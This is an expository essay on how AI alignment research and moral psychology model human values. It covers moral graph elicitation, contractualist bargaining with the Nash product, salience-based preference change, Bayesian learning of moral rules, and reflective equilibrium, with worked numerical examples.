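In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how AI alignment researchers understand the word "values". They began with four much-cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that discussed values in more than a passing way. They read and scored each one by hand, and found that most never defined values and used preferences as a stand-in. They added the check for a definition only after seeing how few papers gave one. However, three of the four starting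 papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so the papers citing them were likely to talk about preferences, and the result is weaker evidence about alignment research that builds on other work.

### Values as things people attend to

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) define a *thick model of value* as any model that specifies what a value is and how values relate to each other, but leaves open which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but not what anyone can say. A designer might count something as a value only if people consider it part of living well, or only if a community's practices support it. She might ask whether a norm serves a recognisable purpose, such as helping people with different interests live together, or require that a new value improve on an old one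 in a way people can point to.

Edelman and colleagues object that the same ranking can reflect an addiction, a passing fad or a deep commitment. Written principles don't solve this problem. One public consultation on how a chatbot should behave produced "The AI should be fun", which gives a developer very little guidance.

The most developed of these methods is *moral graph elicitation*, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) present in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open, but this criterion is merely instrumental. Looking for a place quiet enough for an intimate conversation reflects a value, because she wants to honour closeness for its own sake.

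Participants first see a question someone might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. A language model then interviews each participant about how the chatbot should respond. It asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to at the time, until it can write a *values card* with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. This format distinguishes people who use the same word differently. Of three people who say they value honesty, one might attend to the limits of their evidence, another to how a listener could misread them, and the third to whether their words feel true to who they are. A survey that estimated a single weight for honesty would count them as agreeing.

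The interview can also change what a participant seems to believe. Edelman and colleagues describe people who at first wanted the chatbot to tell the girl not to have an abortion because the Bible forbids it. On reflection, they said they attended to things like whether she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. The second answer is easier to reconcile with other people's. But somebody who believes that abortion is wrong holds a moral view, even if she puts it as a slogan. A list of things to attend to has no obvious place for a flat prohibition. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, but they would probably say the same if the interview had helped them form a new value.

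### Which value is wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues ask participants which of two values is *wiser* in a given context, rather than taking a vote on the cards or averaging them. A person considers value V wiser than value W in some context if, once she has learned to choose by V, she no longer needs to choose by W there. This could be because V captures what was important about W, or because V balances W against something else that matters. Each judgment adds an arrow from W to V, labelled with the context. The cards and arrows together form the *moral graph*, which an algorithm can search for the values that the arrows tend to point to.

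The result can differ from a vote. Suppose 100 people consider how a transplant committee should treat patients who used to drink heavily. Sixty write cards about personal responsibility and 30 about compassion. The other 10, mostly people who have recovered from addiction, write about whether the patient has the support to stay sober. A vote would choose responsibility. But suppose most people in all three groups agree that somebody who moves from responsibility to compassion, or from compassion to attending to support, has become wiser. The arrows then lead to the card that only 10 people wrote. Klingefjord and colleagues saw something like this in their trial, where values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had named them as experts beforehand.

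The trial involved a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. These figures are remarkably high for a topic like abortion, but they measure satisfaction with the process, not whether the cards predict how participants would judge a new case. People may also have found the graph fair partly because the interviews had already filtered out the positions they disagreed about most. The researchers left training a model on the graph to later work, and Edelman and colleagues list "still mostly theoretical" among the drawbacks of thick models generally.

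Asking which value is wiser is a pairwise comparison, so a group's answers could form a cycle, and the wording of the cards might affect them. Moral graphs give a designer richer material than kidney surveys do, but they raise the same questions about consistency.

### Imagined agreements

People's reasons often concern what they owe to one another. According to *contractualism*, an act is permissible if it fits principles that the people affected could agree to. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) notes that moral psychologists have long had theories about how people follow rules and how they weigh outcomes, but almost none that involve agreement.

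Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe one. Ideally, everybody affected by a decision would negotiate until they reached an agreement. People rarely have the time or information for that, so they use shortcuts that usually lead to a similar result. The shortcuts differ in how much of the negotiation takes place and in what it is about:

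| | About one case | About how much each person's welfare counts | About a general rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People really negotiate | A citizens' assembly discusses a particular policy | A public health body sets priorities | A legislature debates a law |
| Somebody imagines the negotiation | Virtual bargaining | Working out how much weight an act gives to another person | Universalization |
| Somebody reuses an earlier result | Following precedent | Applying fixed weights | Applying a rule |

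In *virtual bargaining*, a person imagines what everyone affected would say and what they would agree to. Universalization means asking "what if everybody did that?" and is a cruder version of virtual bargaining that assumes everyone will follow the same policy. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* counts universalization as a form of agreement because it shows whether someone is claiming a privilege they could not grant to everyone else.

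The weighted sum from the kidney models is in the bottom row of this table, among the results that people reuse. If Levine and colleagues are right, a participant who adds up life-years and dependents may be applying weights that she thinks people would accept for ordinary cases. She could then abandon those weights in an unusual case without having changed her mind.

The theory is most distinctive in how it explains when people may break a rule. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans loud noise after 10 p.m. On New Year's Eve, every affected neighbour has been invited to a party and has agreed to the noise. The ban exists to protect people who would object, and nobody does, so the party may go on. On the contractualist account, we ask whether the people the rule protects would waive their protection, whereas if rule-breaking carried a fixed penalty, we would have to ask whether the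 fun outweighed it. Similarly, someone may damage a neighbour's property without permission if the neighbour would clearly have consented in order to prevent something worse.

Levine and colleagues ran an experiment on cases like these with language models instead of people. In 120 easy cases, following the rule and imagining a negotiation lead to the same answer, while in 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to apply rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. When told to simulate a negotiation, they got nearly everything right but wrote much longer answers. When a prompt let them choose between the two methods, the results fell in between. The researchers set the correct answers by working out what the negotiation would produce, so the experiment tests whether a model can follow contractualist instructions and isn't evidence that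 people think this way.

Contractualists also disagree about what makes an agreement good. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) follows the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. In his view, we judge each person's objection by its own reasons and compare it with the others. Levine and colleagues instead measure an agreement by how much each person gains from it. Their version is easier to test because it gives a formula.

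### The sum or the product

The formula comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining. It selects the option that maximizes the *product* of everyone's gains over what they would have without an agreement. The usual alternative, which economists call utilitarian, maximizes the sum. Suppose a clinic can divide a scarce treatment between two patients, Ana and Ben, in three ways. Without the treatment, neither would gain any healthy years.

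| | Ana's gain (years) | Ben's gain (years) | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 36 |
| Plan 2 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 70 |
| Plan 3 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 64 |

Plan 1 has the highest sum, and plan 2 has the highest product. Switching from plan 1 to plan 2 takes eight years from Ana and gives Ben only five, so the sum falls. The product rises because it depends on proportional changes, and Ana keeps more than half of her gain while Ben's becomes three and a half times as large. A rule that helps the worse-off patient as much as possible would choose plan 3.

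The product has a practical advantage over the sum, because the unit we use for each person doesn't affect which plan has the highest product. If we measured Ben's gains in months and Ana's in years, plan 3 would have the highest sum, but plan 2 would still have the highest product. That would help with fitted scores, whose size depends partly on how consistently somebody answers. But the product depends heavily on what each person would have without an agreement. If Ana could get eight healthy years from another clinic, her gains would shrink to 10, 2 and 0 years, and plan 1 would have the highest product. She would get the plan most lopsided in her favor because she needed the treatment less. Bargaining often works this way, which is a reason to doubt that it is always fair.

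Levine and colleagues also use the product to say when a shortcut is good enough. A person should pick the method m that maximizes

expected value of (gain of person 1 × gain of person 2 × …) − cost of m

so she should imagine a full negotiation only if the better decision is worth the extra effort. As it stands, though, the formula gives up the product's independence of units. Measuring both patients' gains in months would make the product 144 times as large and leave the cost unchanged, so it would favour more effort for no good reason.

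In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people prefer the sum or the product. They asked American adults to imagine that their local health department wanted comments on three proposals, each of which would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. Participants picked the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the highest sum covers the largest area, a three-dimensional chart in which the one with the highest product fills the largest volume, or both. Each of these four conditions had 102 participants. The table combines the three conditions with charts.

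| | With charts | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum and product disagree: chose the highest product | 72% | 54% |
| Sum and product disagree: chose the highest sum | 14% | 17% |
| Sum and product agree: chose the proposal with both | 71% | 42% |

Guessing would give 33 per cent in each row. Whichever charts people saw, at least two-thirds chose the proposal with the highest product when the rules disagreed, so the preference doesn't depend on seeing a chart that favoured it. The 42 per cent in the bottom row is a reason to be cautious about the answers of participants who had no chart, since many of them missed a proposal that was best by both standards.

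Every benefit in the main scenarios was 1, 51 or 101 units. With three equal groups, and leaving ties aside, the sum and the product can therefore favor different proposals only when one proposal gives every group 51 and the other gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. The first has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201) and the second has the higher sum (203 against 153). Somebody who maximizes the product would choose the first proposal, but so would somebody who always picks an equal split or somebody who refuses to leave any group with almost nothing.

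Moore and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations. They found the same trend in scenarios with random benefits between 1 and 101, though only with participants who had no charts. People also preferred the proposal with the highest product to the one that was best for the worst-off group, and to the one with the highest sum after a penalty for inequality. At some penalty sizes, however, the penalized sum and the product always led to the same choice. Moore and colleagues doubt that anybody was multiplying in their head, and they leave open how people reached their answers. The safest conclusion is that these participants cared about how benefits were distributed as well as the total.

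How much this matters for an AI system depends on the cases it handles. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing datasets. The rules disagreed in only 0.7 per cent of 12,600 Moral Machine cases, but in about 15 per cent of a large collection of everyday dilemmas, where the rules combined considerations for and against an act. The researchers call these figures rough because they depend on how the data are turned into numbers.

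### Reasons as terms in a utility function

The experiment favours a contractualist formula over a utilitarian one, but it is not evidence against rational-choice models. As Moore and colleagues note, maximizing a product is the same as maximizing a sum of logarithms. Someone who always picks the highest product therefore has a complete and transitive ranking. Their utility function is also much like the one that fitted the war experiment, with logarithms instead of square roots.

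A defender of rational choice can extend this reply to everything else in this debate. If people care about promises, or about whether the neighbours consented, she can add a term for each to the utility function. Edelman and colleagues concede that economists can model concern for others, social norms and roles this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a version of the reply in which each value is a feature and the utility function adds up the features.

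They give three answers. First, adding the features up assumes that people can always trade one value against another, which incommensurable values would prevent. Second, a utility function doesn't record why a person makes the trade-offs she does. Third, many values are not features that a designer can simply read off a case. Working out whether an act is helpful, or whether everyone could act the same way, takes further reasoning, which a complete model has to include.

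The last answer doesn't seem to me to refute rational choice, since a utility function can take the result of any amount of reasoning as its input. It is more convincing as advice to designers, because it implies that the hard part comes before anyone estimates a weight.

The reply also becomes less informative the more freely its defender uses it. Suppose the director of a food charity thinks no organisation ought to claim the largest share on offer. She says she ought to take 10 boxes when she can take 10 or 20, but 20 when she can also take 30. If the options are just numbers of boxes, she has ranked 10 above 20 and then 20 above 10. The defender can remove the contradiction by treating "20 boxes, when that is the most available" as a different option from "20 boxes, when somebody could take 30". That is a fair description of what the director cares about. But if the defender may redescribe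 the options after seeing every answer, nobody can contradict herself, and the claim that people have consistent rankings is true whatever they answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about unrestricted utility functions, one of which gives the highest score to whatever a person did.

### Evidence that could separate them

A fair test should fix the features in advance. Researchers could ask people to judge a set of cases and explain their answers, then build one model from the answers alone and another from the answers and explanations. Both models would have to predict judgments in new cases without refitting. In the new cases, either a feature should be present without the reason for valuing it, or the reason should be present without the feature. If the model built without explanations predicted just as well, designers would not need to collect them.

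Rule-breaking would be a good subject for an experiment because contractualist theories make definite predictions about it. The easy cases that Levine and colleagues wrote differ from the hard ones both in the size of the benefit from breaking the rule, which is small, and in who receives it, which is only the rule-breaker. An experiment could vary these separately, along with whether the person protected by the rule would consent. If people treat consent as one more consideration, a large enough benefit to others should make up for its absence, and the trade-off between consent and benefit estimated from cases about noisy parties should help predict judgments about damaged fences. If people ask what those affected would agree to, consent should change the verdict in both settings even when the total benefit stays the same. A model with an added term for consent could fit that pattern afterwards,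 but only a contractualist would have predicted it in a new setting.

Kidney surveys could include a smaller version of this test. The interviewee who counted one child the same as two did so because losing a parent is enormous for any child. Researchers could ask her about a patient who supports an adult brother. Her reason suggests that the brother should count for less than a child, but a model whose only input is the number of dependents has to treat them alike.

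## Models of how moral views are learned and revised

The models described so far represent a person's moral views at one moment. But four of the 20 people in the kidney interviews changed their minds about a feature while explaining it, and most people change some of their moral views over a lifetime. To represent these changes, a model has to specify what a person carries over from one judgment to the next and what kind of event changes it.

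### New facts and fixed preferences

In the standard model, a rational person changes her beliefs about facts but never her basic preferences. As Dietrich and List (2011) explain in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, her preferences over outcomes are fixed, and her preferences over policies depend on the outcomes she expects from them. She therefore changes her mind about a policy only when she learns something about its likely effects. She revises her beliefs by *Bayes' rule*. To get her new odds on a claim, she multiplies her earlier odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

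Suppose a country is considering a policy of taking organs from everyone who dies in hospital, unless they have opted out. A voter thinks the policy has a 30 per cent chance of allowing 100 more transplants a year and will otherwise make no difference. She also thinks that taking organs from people who would have objected is a wrong as serious as losing 40 transplants. The expected gain is 30 transplants, so she opposes the policy. Then she reads a study whose result is four times as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't. Her odds that it works rise from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of about 63 per cent. The expected gain is now 63 transplants, so she supports the policy, although she still counts the wrong as equal to 40.

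This accounts for much ordinary moral change. It is also convenient for designers, because a hospital can update a kidney program's estimates of how many years of life a transplant will add when new medical data come in, without changing the participants' weights.

The treatment works less well for changes that people regard as turning points. Dietrich and List imagine a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and someone who gives up racist views after becoming close to a new neighbour. The businessman presumably knew before the crash that life is short, which weakens the defence that he changed because he learned it.

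### When a different consideration becomes salient

Dietrich and List propose that options differ along several dimensions, of which only some are *motivationally salient* to a person at any time. A salient dimension is one that influences what she prefers. She may know perfectly well how the options compare on the others without being moved by it. The utility of an option x is then

u(x) = the sum of v_j(x_j) over the salient dimensions j

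where x_j is the option's position on dimension j, and v_j is the value she gives to that position. The values stay the same throughout her life, and only the set of salient dimensions changes.

Suppose a committee member values each year of life gained at 0.08, each dependent at 0.5 and each year on the waiting list at 0.1. Patient A would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited six years. Patient B would gain 10 years, has two dependents and has waited one year.

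| Salient dimensions | Score of A | Score of B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained | 1.6 | 0.8 | A |
| Years gained, dependents | 1.6 | 1.8 | B |
| Years gained, dependents, waiting time | 2.2 | 1.9 | A |

Her preference reverses twice, although she has learned nothing new about either patient.

Dietrich and List derive the formula from two main conditions. The first is that a person is indifferent between two options that are alike on every salient dimension. The second, in its simple version, is that a newly salient dimension can change her preference between two options only if they differ on it. They prove that, given some technical assumptions, including that at least three dimensions could matter to her, anyone who meets both conditions has preferences of this additive form.

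Dietrich and List later gave a more general version in *Where do preferences come from?* (2012). They replace the values with a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, which they call a *weighing relation*. In their example, someone choosing a cake ranks sweet and healthy first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. When only sweetness is salient, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. When both properties are salient, she prefers the healthy one. Because she ranks whole combinations, one property can change how much another matters. This version could represent the interviewees who counted dependents only when the patient was young.

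Dietrich and List argue that a dimension can stop being salient to a person without any loss of information. Someone who grows rich, for example, may stop caring how a policy affects the poor without forgetting anything he knew about poverty. This is their answer to a defender of the standard treatment, who might say that a person has learned something when a dimension becomes salient. They also describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects to want wine once he is inside. He is predicting a change in his own preferences, which would not make sense if they were fixed.

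The theory needs extra assumptions before anyone can test it, because it doesn't specify what makes a consideration salient. Dietrich and List give the example of assuming that at most three yes-or-no properties can be salient at once. A person could then sort options into no more than 2³ = 8 ranks, so someone who reliably distinguished nine would refute the theory combined with that assumption.

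If salience changes from one answer to the next, each answer still comes from a transitive ranking, so a person's answers would look like the mixture of rankings that best fitted the data of Regenwetter and colleagues. Surveys probably affect salience too. A kidney survey that lists every patient's dependents draws participants' attention to them, so the fitted weight could be right for the survey but too high when the same people read about a transplant in the news.

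Dietrich and List's model can't represent a person who has always considered dependents and gradually comes to think they matter more. Her preferences can change in the model, but how she weighs the reasons behind them is fixed, and Dietrich and List say little about how she came to weigh them that way.

### Working out a rule from examples

Much of what children see of morality is particular incidents, such as an adult scolding someone for dropping a wrapper or telling a child to give back a toy. Many general rules would fit these incidents. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his collaborators argue that people use Bayesian inference to choose among them.

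Their main tool is the *size principle*, which psychologists first used to explain how children learn words. If the examples fit both a narrow rule and a wide one, they favour the narrow rule, and each further example favours it more. Suppose the narrow rule forbids 4 kinds of act, and the wide rule forbids those and 4 others. If the examples are a random sample of what the rule forbids, the chance of getting any particular kind of example is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide one. After five examples that fit both rules, the comparison is

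(1/4)⁵ ÷ (1/8)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32

so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1. A learner who began with no preference between the rules should now be about 97 per cent confident in the narrow one. If she began by thinking the wide rule ten times as likely, she should now favour the narrow rule by 3.2 to 1. The reasoning is that under the wide rule, it would be quite a coincidence for all five examples to fall in the same half.

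*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the size principle to explain why people distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. A narrow, *act-based* rule against littering forbids only dropping litter, while a wider rule also forbids walking past litter that someone else dropped. Since children mostly hear complaints about people who drop litter, the size principle leads them to the act-based rule. This statistical account doesn't rely on emotion or an innate moral grammar, which other psychologists have used to explain such distinctions.

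However, the size principle is too weak to explain one of the findings. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants inferred that a rule was act-based after seeing a single violation, but in the example above, one violation favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people also have an *overhypothesis*, an expectation about rules in general that they form from the rules they already know. If 18 of the 20 rules a person knows are act-based, she should start with odds of 9 to 1 that a new rule is act-based. A single violation then raises the odds to 18 to 1, or a probability of 95 per cent.

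An innate bias towards act-based rules could produce the same response. Teaching people several rules of the wider kind first could separate the explanations. If their expectation of act-based rules comes from experience, this teaching should weaken it.

In his book *Rational Rules*, Nichols extends the approach to other parts of morality, including the principle that people are free to do whatever no rule forbids. All of these inferences depend on how the learner assumes her examples were selected. If adults complain only about what they happen to notice, and they notice someone dropping a wrapper far more often than someone failing to pick one up, then five complaints about droppers provide little evidence about whether the rule covers both. A learner who realised this would apply the size principle much more cautiously, or not at all.

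The account also predicts that examples fitting the narrow rule will gradually strengthen a learner's belief in it, but that a single clear example outside it, such as an adult scolding someone for walking past litter, can overturn that belief at once. Bayesian inference explains how people discover the rules that others follow, but accepting those rules is a further step. A tourist, for example, can work out exactly what a country's blasphemy rule forbids without coming to believe that blasphemy is wrong.

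### Taking on other people's values

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model both steps. In their model, a person makes decisions by adding up everyone's welfare, with a different weight for each individual. The weight she gives to person j is

weight on j = her feelings about j + the weights of all the principles that apply to j

The principles are kinds of relationship, such as being family, belonging to the same group, having helped each other, belonging to a wider cooperative community, or simply being a person. Her brother counts under several of these, while a stranger abroad may count only under the last. She needs only a few weights to decide how much anyone matters, including people she has never met.

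In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, a learner infers other people's weights from what they do, using a hierarchical Bayesian model like the one Kim and colleagues later fitted to Moral Machine data. She then sets her own weights in two ways, called *external alignment* and *internal alignment*.

In external alignment, she brings her weights closer to those of the people she values. For each person, the model adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between their weights and hers, multiplied by how much she values them. For a given set of people, the total penalty is smallest when her weights are an average of theirs, with each person counted in proportion to how much she values them. Suppose she values her mother at 0.9 and a neighbour at 0.3, and their weights on the principle that every person matters are 0.1 and 0.5. Her weight becomes (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 1.2 = 0.2. Her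 new weights may lead her to start valuing other people, whose weights then enter the average.

Averaging can spread a value through a society but can't create one that nobody held. Internal alignment can create one, because a person adjusts her principles to fit her feelings about individuals. For example, a person might give a weight of 0.6 to members of her own group and 0.1 to people in general. She knows two people in her group and two outside it, and she becomes close friends with one of the outsiders. She then chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between the values they imply for these four people and how much she now values each of them.

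| | Each group member | New friend | Other outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from her principles before | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| How much she values them, including her feelings | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Weight from her principles after one adjustment | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Her weight on people in general has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, and her weight on her group has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. She now gives more weight to the other outsider too, although nothing has happened between them. If she had known ten outsiders instead of two, one friendship would have raised her weight on people in general only to 0.16. The model therefore implies that a single attachment changes people less when they already have views about many outsiders.

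Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the two processes as loving a saint and loving a sinner. Someone inspired by Martin Luther King can copy his values. Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of the runaway slave Jim, has no such values to copy and has to widen his principles to include him. Hatred can narrow principles in the same way. But people can also remove the inconsistency in other ways. A father with homophobic views who learns that his child is gay may come to care more about people in general, but he may also decide that his child is an exception, or care less about his child. The model doesn't predict which he will do.

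The evidence for these models comes from simulations. In one, 20 artificial people with narrow loyalties raised a new generation, some of whom also looked up to an impartial exemplar. Values shifted within that generation, and shifted further when the exemplar influenced 75 per cent of the learners instead of 25. Later generations kept the change, but it grew only if they also admired the exemplar. Such simulations can show that the models' assumptions are enough to produce rapid change, but not whether real people average the values of those they love or reconcile their inconsistencies.

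### Learning from how things turn out

A person can also learn from her own decisions without copying anyone. In *reinforcement learning*, she attaches a value V to an action and updates it after each outcome:

new V = V + a(r − V)

Here r is how good the outcome was and a, between 0 and 1, is how fast she learns. r − V is the *prediction error*, the amount by which the outcome was better or worse than she expected. Suppose she has no view about white lies, so V = 0, and learns at a rate of 0.2. After three lies that turn out well (r = 1), V rises to 0.2, then 0.36, then about 0.49. If the fourth goes badly (r = −1), V drops to 0.19. The bad outcome undoes more than half the effect of the three good ones because it is much further from what she expected.

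In 2013, Fiery Cushman and the psychologist Molly Crockett each used this idea to explain why people both follow moral rules and weigh consequences. They distinguished two systems. A *model-free* system stores the value of an action based on its past results, as in the formula, but not why it turned out well or badly. A *model-based* system predicts what an action would lead to in the current case. If someone's model-free system has attached a low value to pushing people, she may feel that pushing a man is wrong even when she can see that it would save five others.

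Researchers can separate model-based from model-free learning with a two-step task, which *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* adapts to a choice between obeying a moral rule and saving a larger group. Each choice usually leads to one situation but occasionally to another, and the situation determines how likely a good outcome is. If a choice leads to its less usual situation and the outcome is good, a model-free learner repeats the choice because it went well, while a model-based learner switches because the other choice is more likely to lead back to that situation. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues found that people relied more on model-free learning when learning to avoid harming others than when learning to avoid harming themselves.

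In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) propose that people also learn which decision strategy to trust. If cost–benefit reasoning leads a person to lie and the lie turns out badly, she may trust that reasoning less, even in decisions that have nothing to do with lying. In their model, V is the value of a strategy, and r is the person's moral evaluation of the decision after seeing its consequences.

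They tested this in four experiments with 2,328 participants in total. Each participant faced 13 realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and a simple count of costs and benefits favoured the other. After each choice, they read the outcome. For some participants, the cost–benefit option always led to good outcomes and the rule option to bad ones; for the rest, the reverse was true. The table gives the share who chose the cost–benefit option in the first experiment.

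| | First dilemma | Last dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Cost–benefit option always turned out well | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| Rule option always turned out well | 55.7% | 44.3% |

The groups began about 4 percentage points apart and ended 24 points apart in the opposite direction. Maier and colleagues designed the dilemmas so that learning to act or to hold back could not by itself explain this change. The cost–benefit option meant acting in some dilemmas, such as pushing a man, and refraining in others, so "yes" sometimes turned out well and sometimes badly for the same person. For many participants, computational models in which people learn about strategies fit the choices better than models in which they learn about actions.

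The learning also carried over to other tasks. In an earlier version of the work, *Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs. Cost-Benefit Reasoning* (2023), Maier, Cheung and colleagues report that it affected answers to a questionnaire about utilitarian views. Later experiments found effects on donations of real money, but only among people who had learned about strategies. To test whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, the fourth experiment included a further study that participants believed other researchers were running. Those who had learned about strategies still showed the effect in that study.

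This is the most direct experimental evidence in this area that experience can change how people make moral decisions. But outcomes in real life rarely favour one strategy 13 times in a row, and many participants kept choosing the option that had always turned out badly. In the fourth experiment, 61 per cent said the outcomes were a good reflection of whether they had made the right decision, which suggests that a sizeable minority did not judge their choices by their outcomes.

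It is also less clear that anyone's basic preferences changed. Someone who always wanted the best result would have good reason to follow rules more often if she found that her estimates of harms and benefits kept proving wrong. She would have changed a factual belief about which method works, as the standard treatment allows. Maier and colleagues' model-based version works this way, because a person in it estimates the probability that each strategy will lead to a good outcome. For a designer, this means that a survey participant who follows a rule may think the rule matters in itself or may just distrust her own predictions. If she distrusts her predictions, she might be happy for a system with better ones to break the rule.

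*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* reports a different kind of experiment, in which participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save and the researchers told them whether each choice was correct. Participants learned new moral rules over 30 trials, then completed 20 test trials. This shows that people can learn an unfamiliar moral rule quickly, but they could have done so without believing in it, much as players learn the rules of a game. Maier and colleagues avoided this problem by letting participants judge the outcomes for themselves.

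People may also learn from outcomes whose welfare to consider. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* applies the same kind of update to the weight a person gives each group, raising it when considering the group's welfare leads to a better outcome than expected. The simulated people live either in markets, which reward cooperation with strangers, or in settings that reward exploiting them. According to UC Irvine's announcement of Lieder's talk *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), people learn to give more weight to distant others when they attend to how their past actions affected those others.

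### Making judgments and principles fit

People sometimes revise a moral view because they notice that it conflicts with another of their views, even without any new outcome, fact or influence. In 2016, the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Derek Powell proposed that moral reasoning is largely a search for *coherence*. They describe a person's principles, judgments of cases, factual beliefs and feelings as a network in which some elements support each other and others conflict. When a new case disturbs the network, the person adjusts the elements to satisfy as many of the connections as possible, with stronger connections counting for more.

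A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. A person considers three claims: that people should always save the most lives, that doctors must not kill, and that the surgeon may kill the visitor. We can score her possible positions in a simplified version of such a network. The principle of saving the most lives supports letting the surgeon kill, so she gets 3 points if she accepts both claims or rejects both. The ban on killing conflicts with letting the surgeon kill, so she gets 5 points if she accepts exactly one of those claims. She also gets 4 points for accepting the ban and 2 for accepting the principle, because each appeals to her in its own right.

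| Position | Coherence score |
|---|---|
| Keeps the principle, drops the ban, allows the killing | 10 |
| Keeps the principle and the ban, forbids the killing | 11 |
| Drops the principle, keeps the ban, forbids the killing | 12 |
| Keeps the principle and the ban, allows the killing | 9 |

The most coherent position is to give up the principle. If the principle had appealed to her twice as much, scoring 4 points instead of 2, the most coherent position would have been to keep it and tolerate the conflict.

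In a utility model, weights influence judgments. In a coherence network, judgments also influence the weights and can change factual beliefs. For example, someone who decides that the surgeon must not kill the visitor may come to think that the transplants would probably have failed. If that happens often, designers can't separate a participant's values from her factual estimates as neatly as the standard treatment suggests.

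Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether one case can change a person's belief in a general principle. In two experiments, participants considered a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority judge that it is wrong to act for the greater good. That judgment contradicted a utilitarian principle they otherwise strongly endorsed. After considering the dilemma, participants believed in the principle less, and they still did when the researchers asked again later.

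The standard treatment has trouble explaining this result, because a made-up dilemma gives people no new information about the world. The result fits a coherence model well. It would also fit Dietrich and List's theory if the dilemma had drawn attention to a neglected consideration, though one might then expect support for the principle to recover once participants stopped thinking about the dilemma. A Bayesian could say that participants treated their own reaction to the case as evidence against the principle. Some participants may simply have wanted their later answers to match their earlier ones. A good follow-up study would test participants on new cases that the principle covers but that don't resemble the original dilemma. If people had really revised the principle, their judgments about those cases should change too.

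Philosophers call the end point of this kind of adjustment *reflective equilibrium*. A person reaches it when her principles and her judgments of cases fit together after she has revised each in light of the other. John Rawls made the method famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* adds that a judgment can also be a general claim, such as "Slavery is wrong," if the person actually believes it, while a principle is a proposed summary of her outlook.

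Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model. A person has a set of commitments, which are the claims she accepts, and a theory, which is a small set of principles. The model scores each combination by

score = α₁ × account + α₂ × systematicity + α₃ × faithfulness

*Account* is high when the theory implies her commitments and contradicts none of them. *Systematicity* is high when a few principles have many implications. *Faithfulness* is high when she has kept the commitments she started with. The three weights α set how much each one matters.

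She improves the score by alternating between two steps. First she keeps her commitments and picks the theory that fits them best, then she keeps that theory and revises her commitments, and she repeats these steps until neither changes anything. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, the web page of DebateLab@KIT's project, states that the process always reaches such a stopping point. There are finitely many combinations and she never moves to a worse one, so she can't keep going forever. She may still miss the best combination, since reaching a better one might require changing theory and commitments at the same time.

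Suppose a committee member starts with judgments on ten kidney cases. A theory with three principles implies all ten judgments, while a theory whose only principle is to maximise years of life implies eight and contradicts two. For simplicity, account is the share of her current judgments that the theory implies, systematicity is 1 minus a tenth for each principle after the first, and faithfulness is the share of her original judgments that she has kept. The table compares two sets of weights, in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness.

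| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.35, 0.15, 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three principles, original judgments | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| One principle, original judgments | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| One principle, two judgments revised | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

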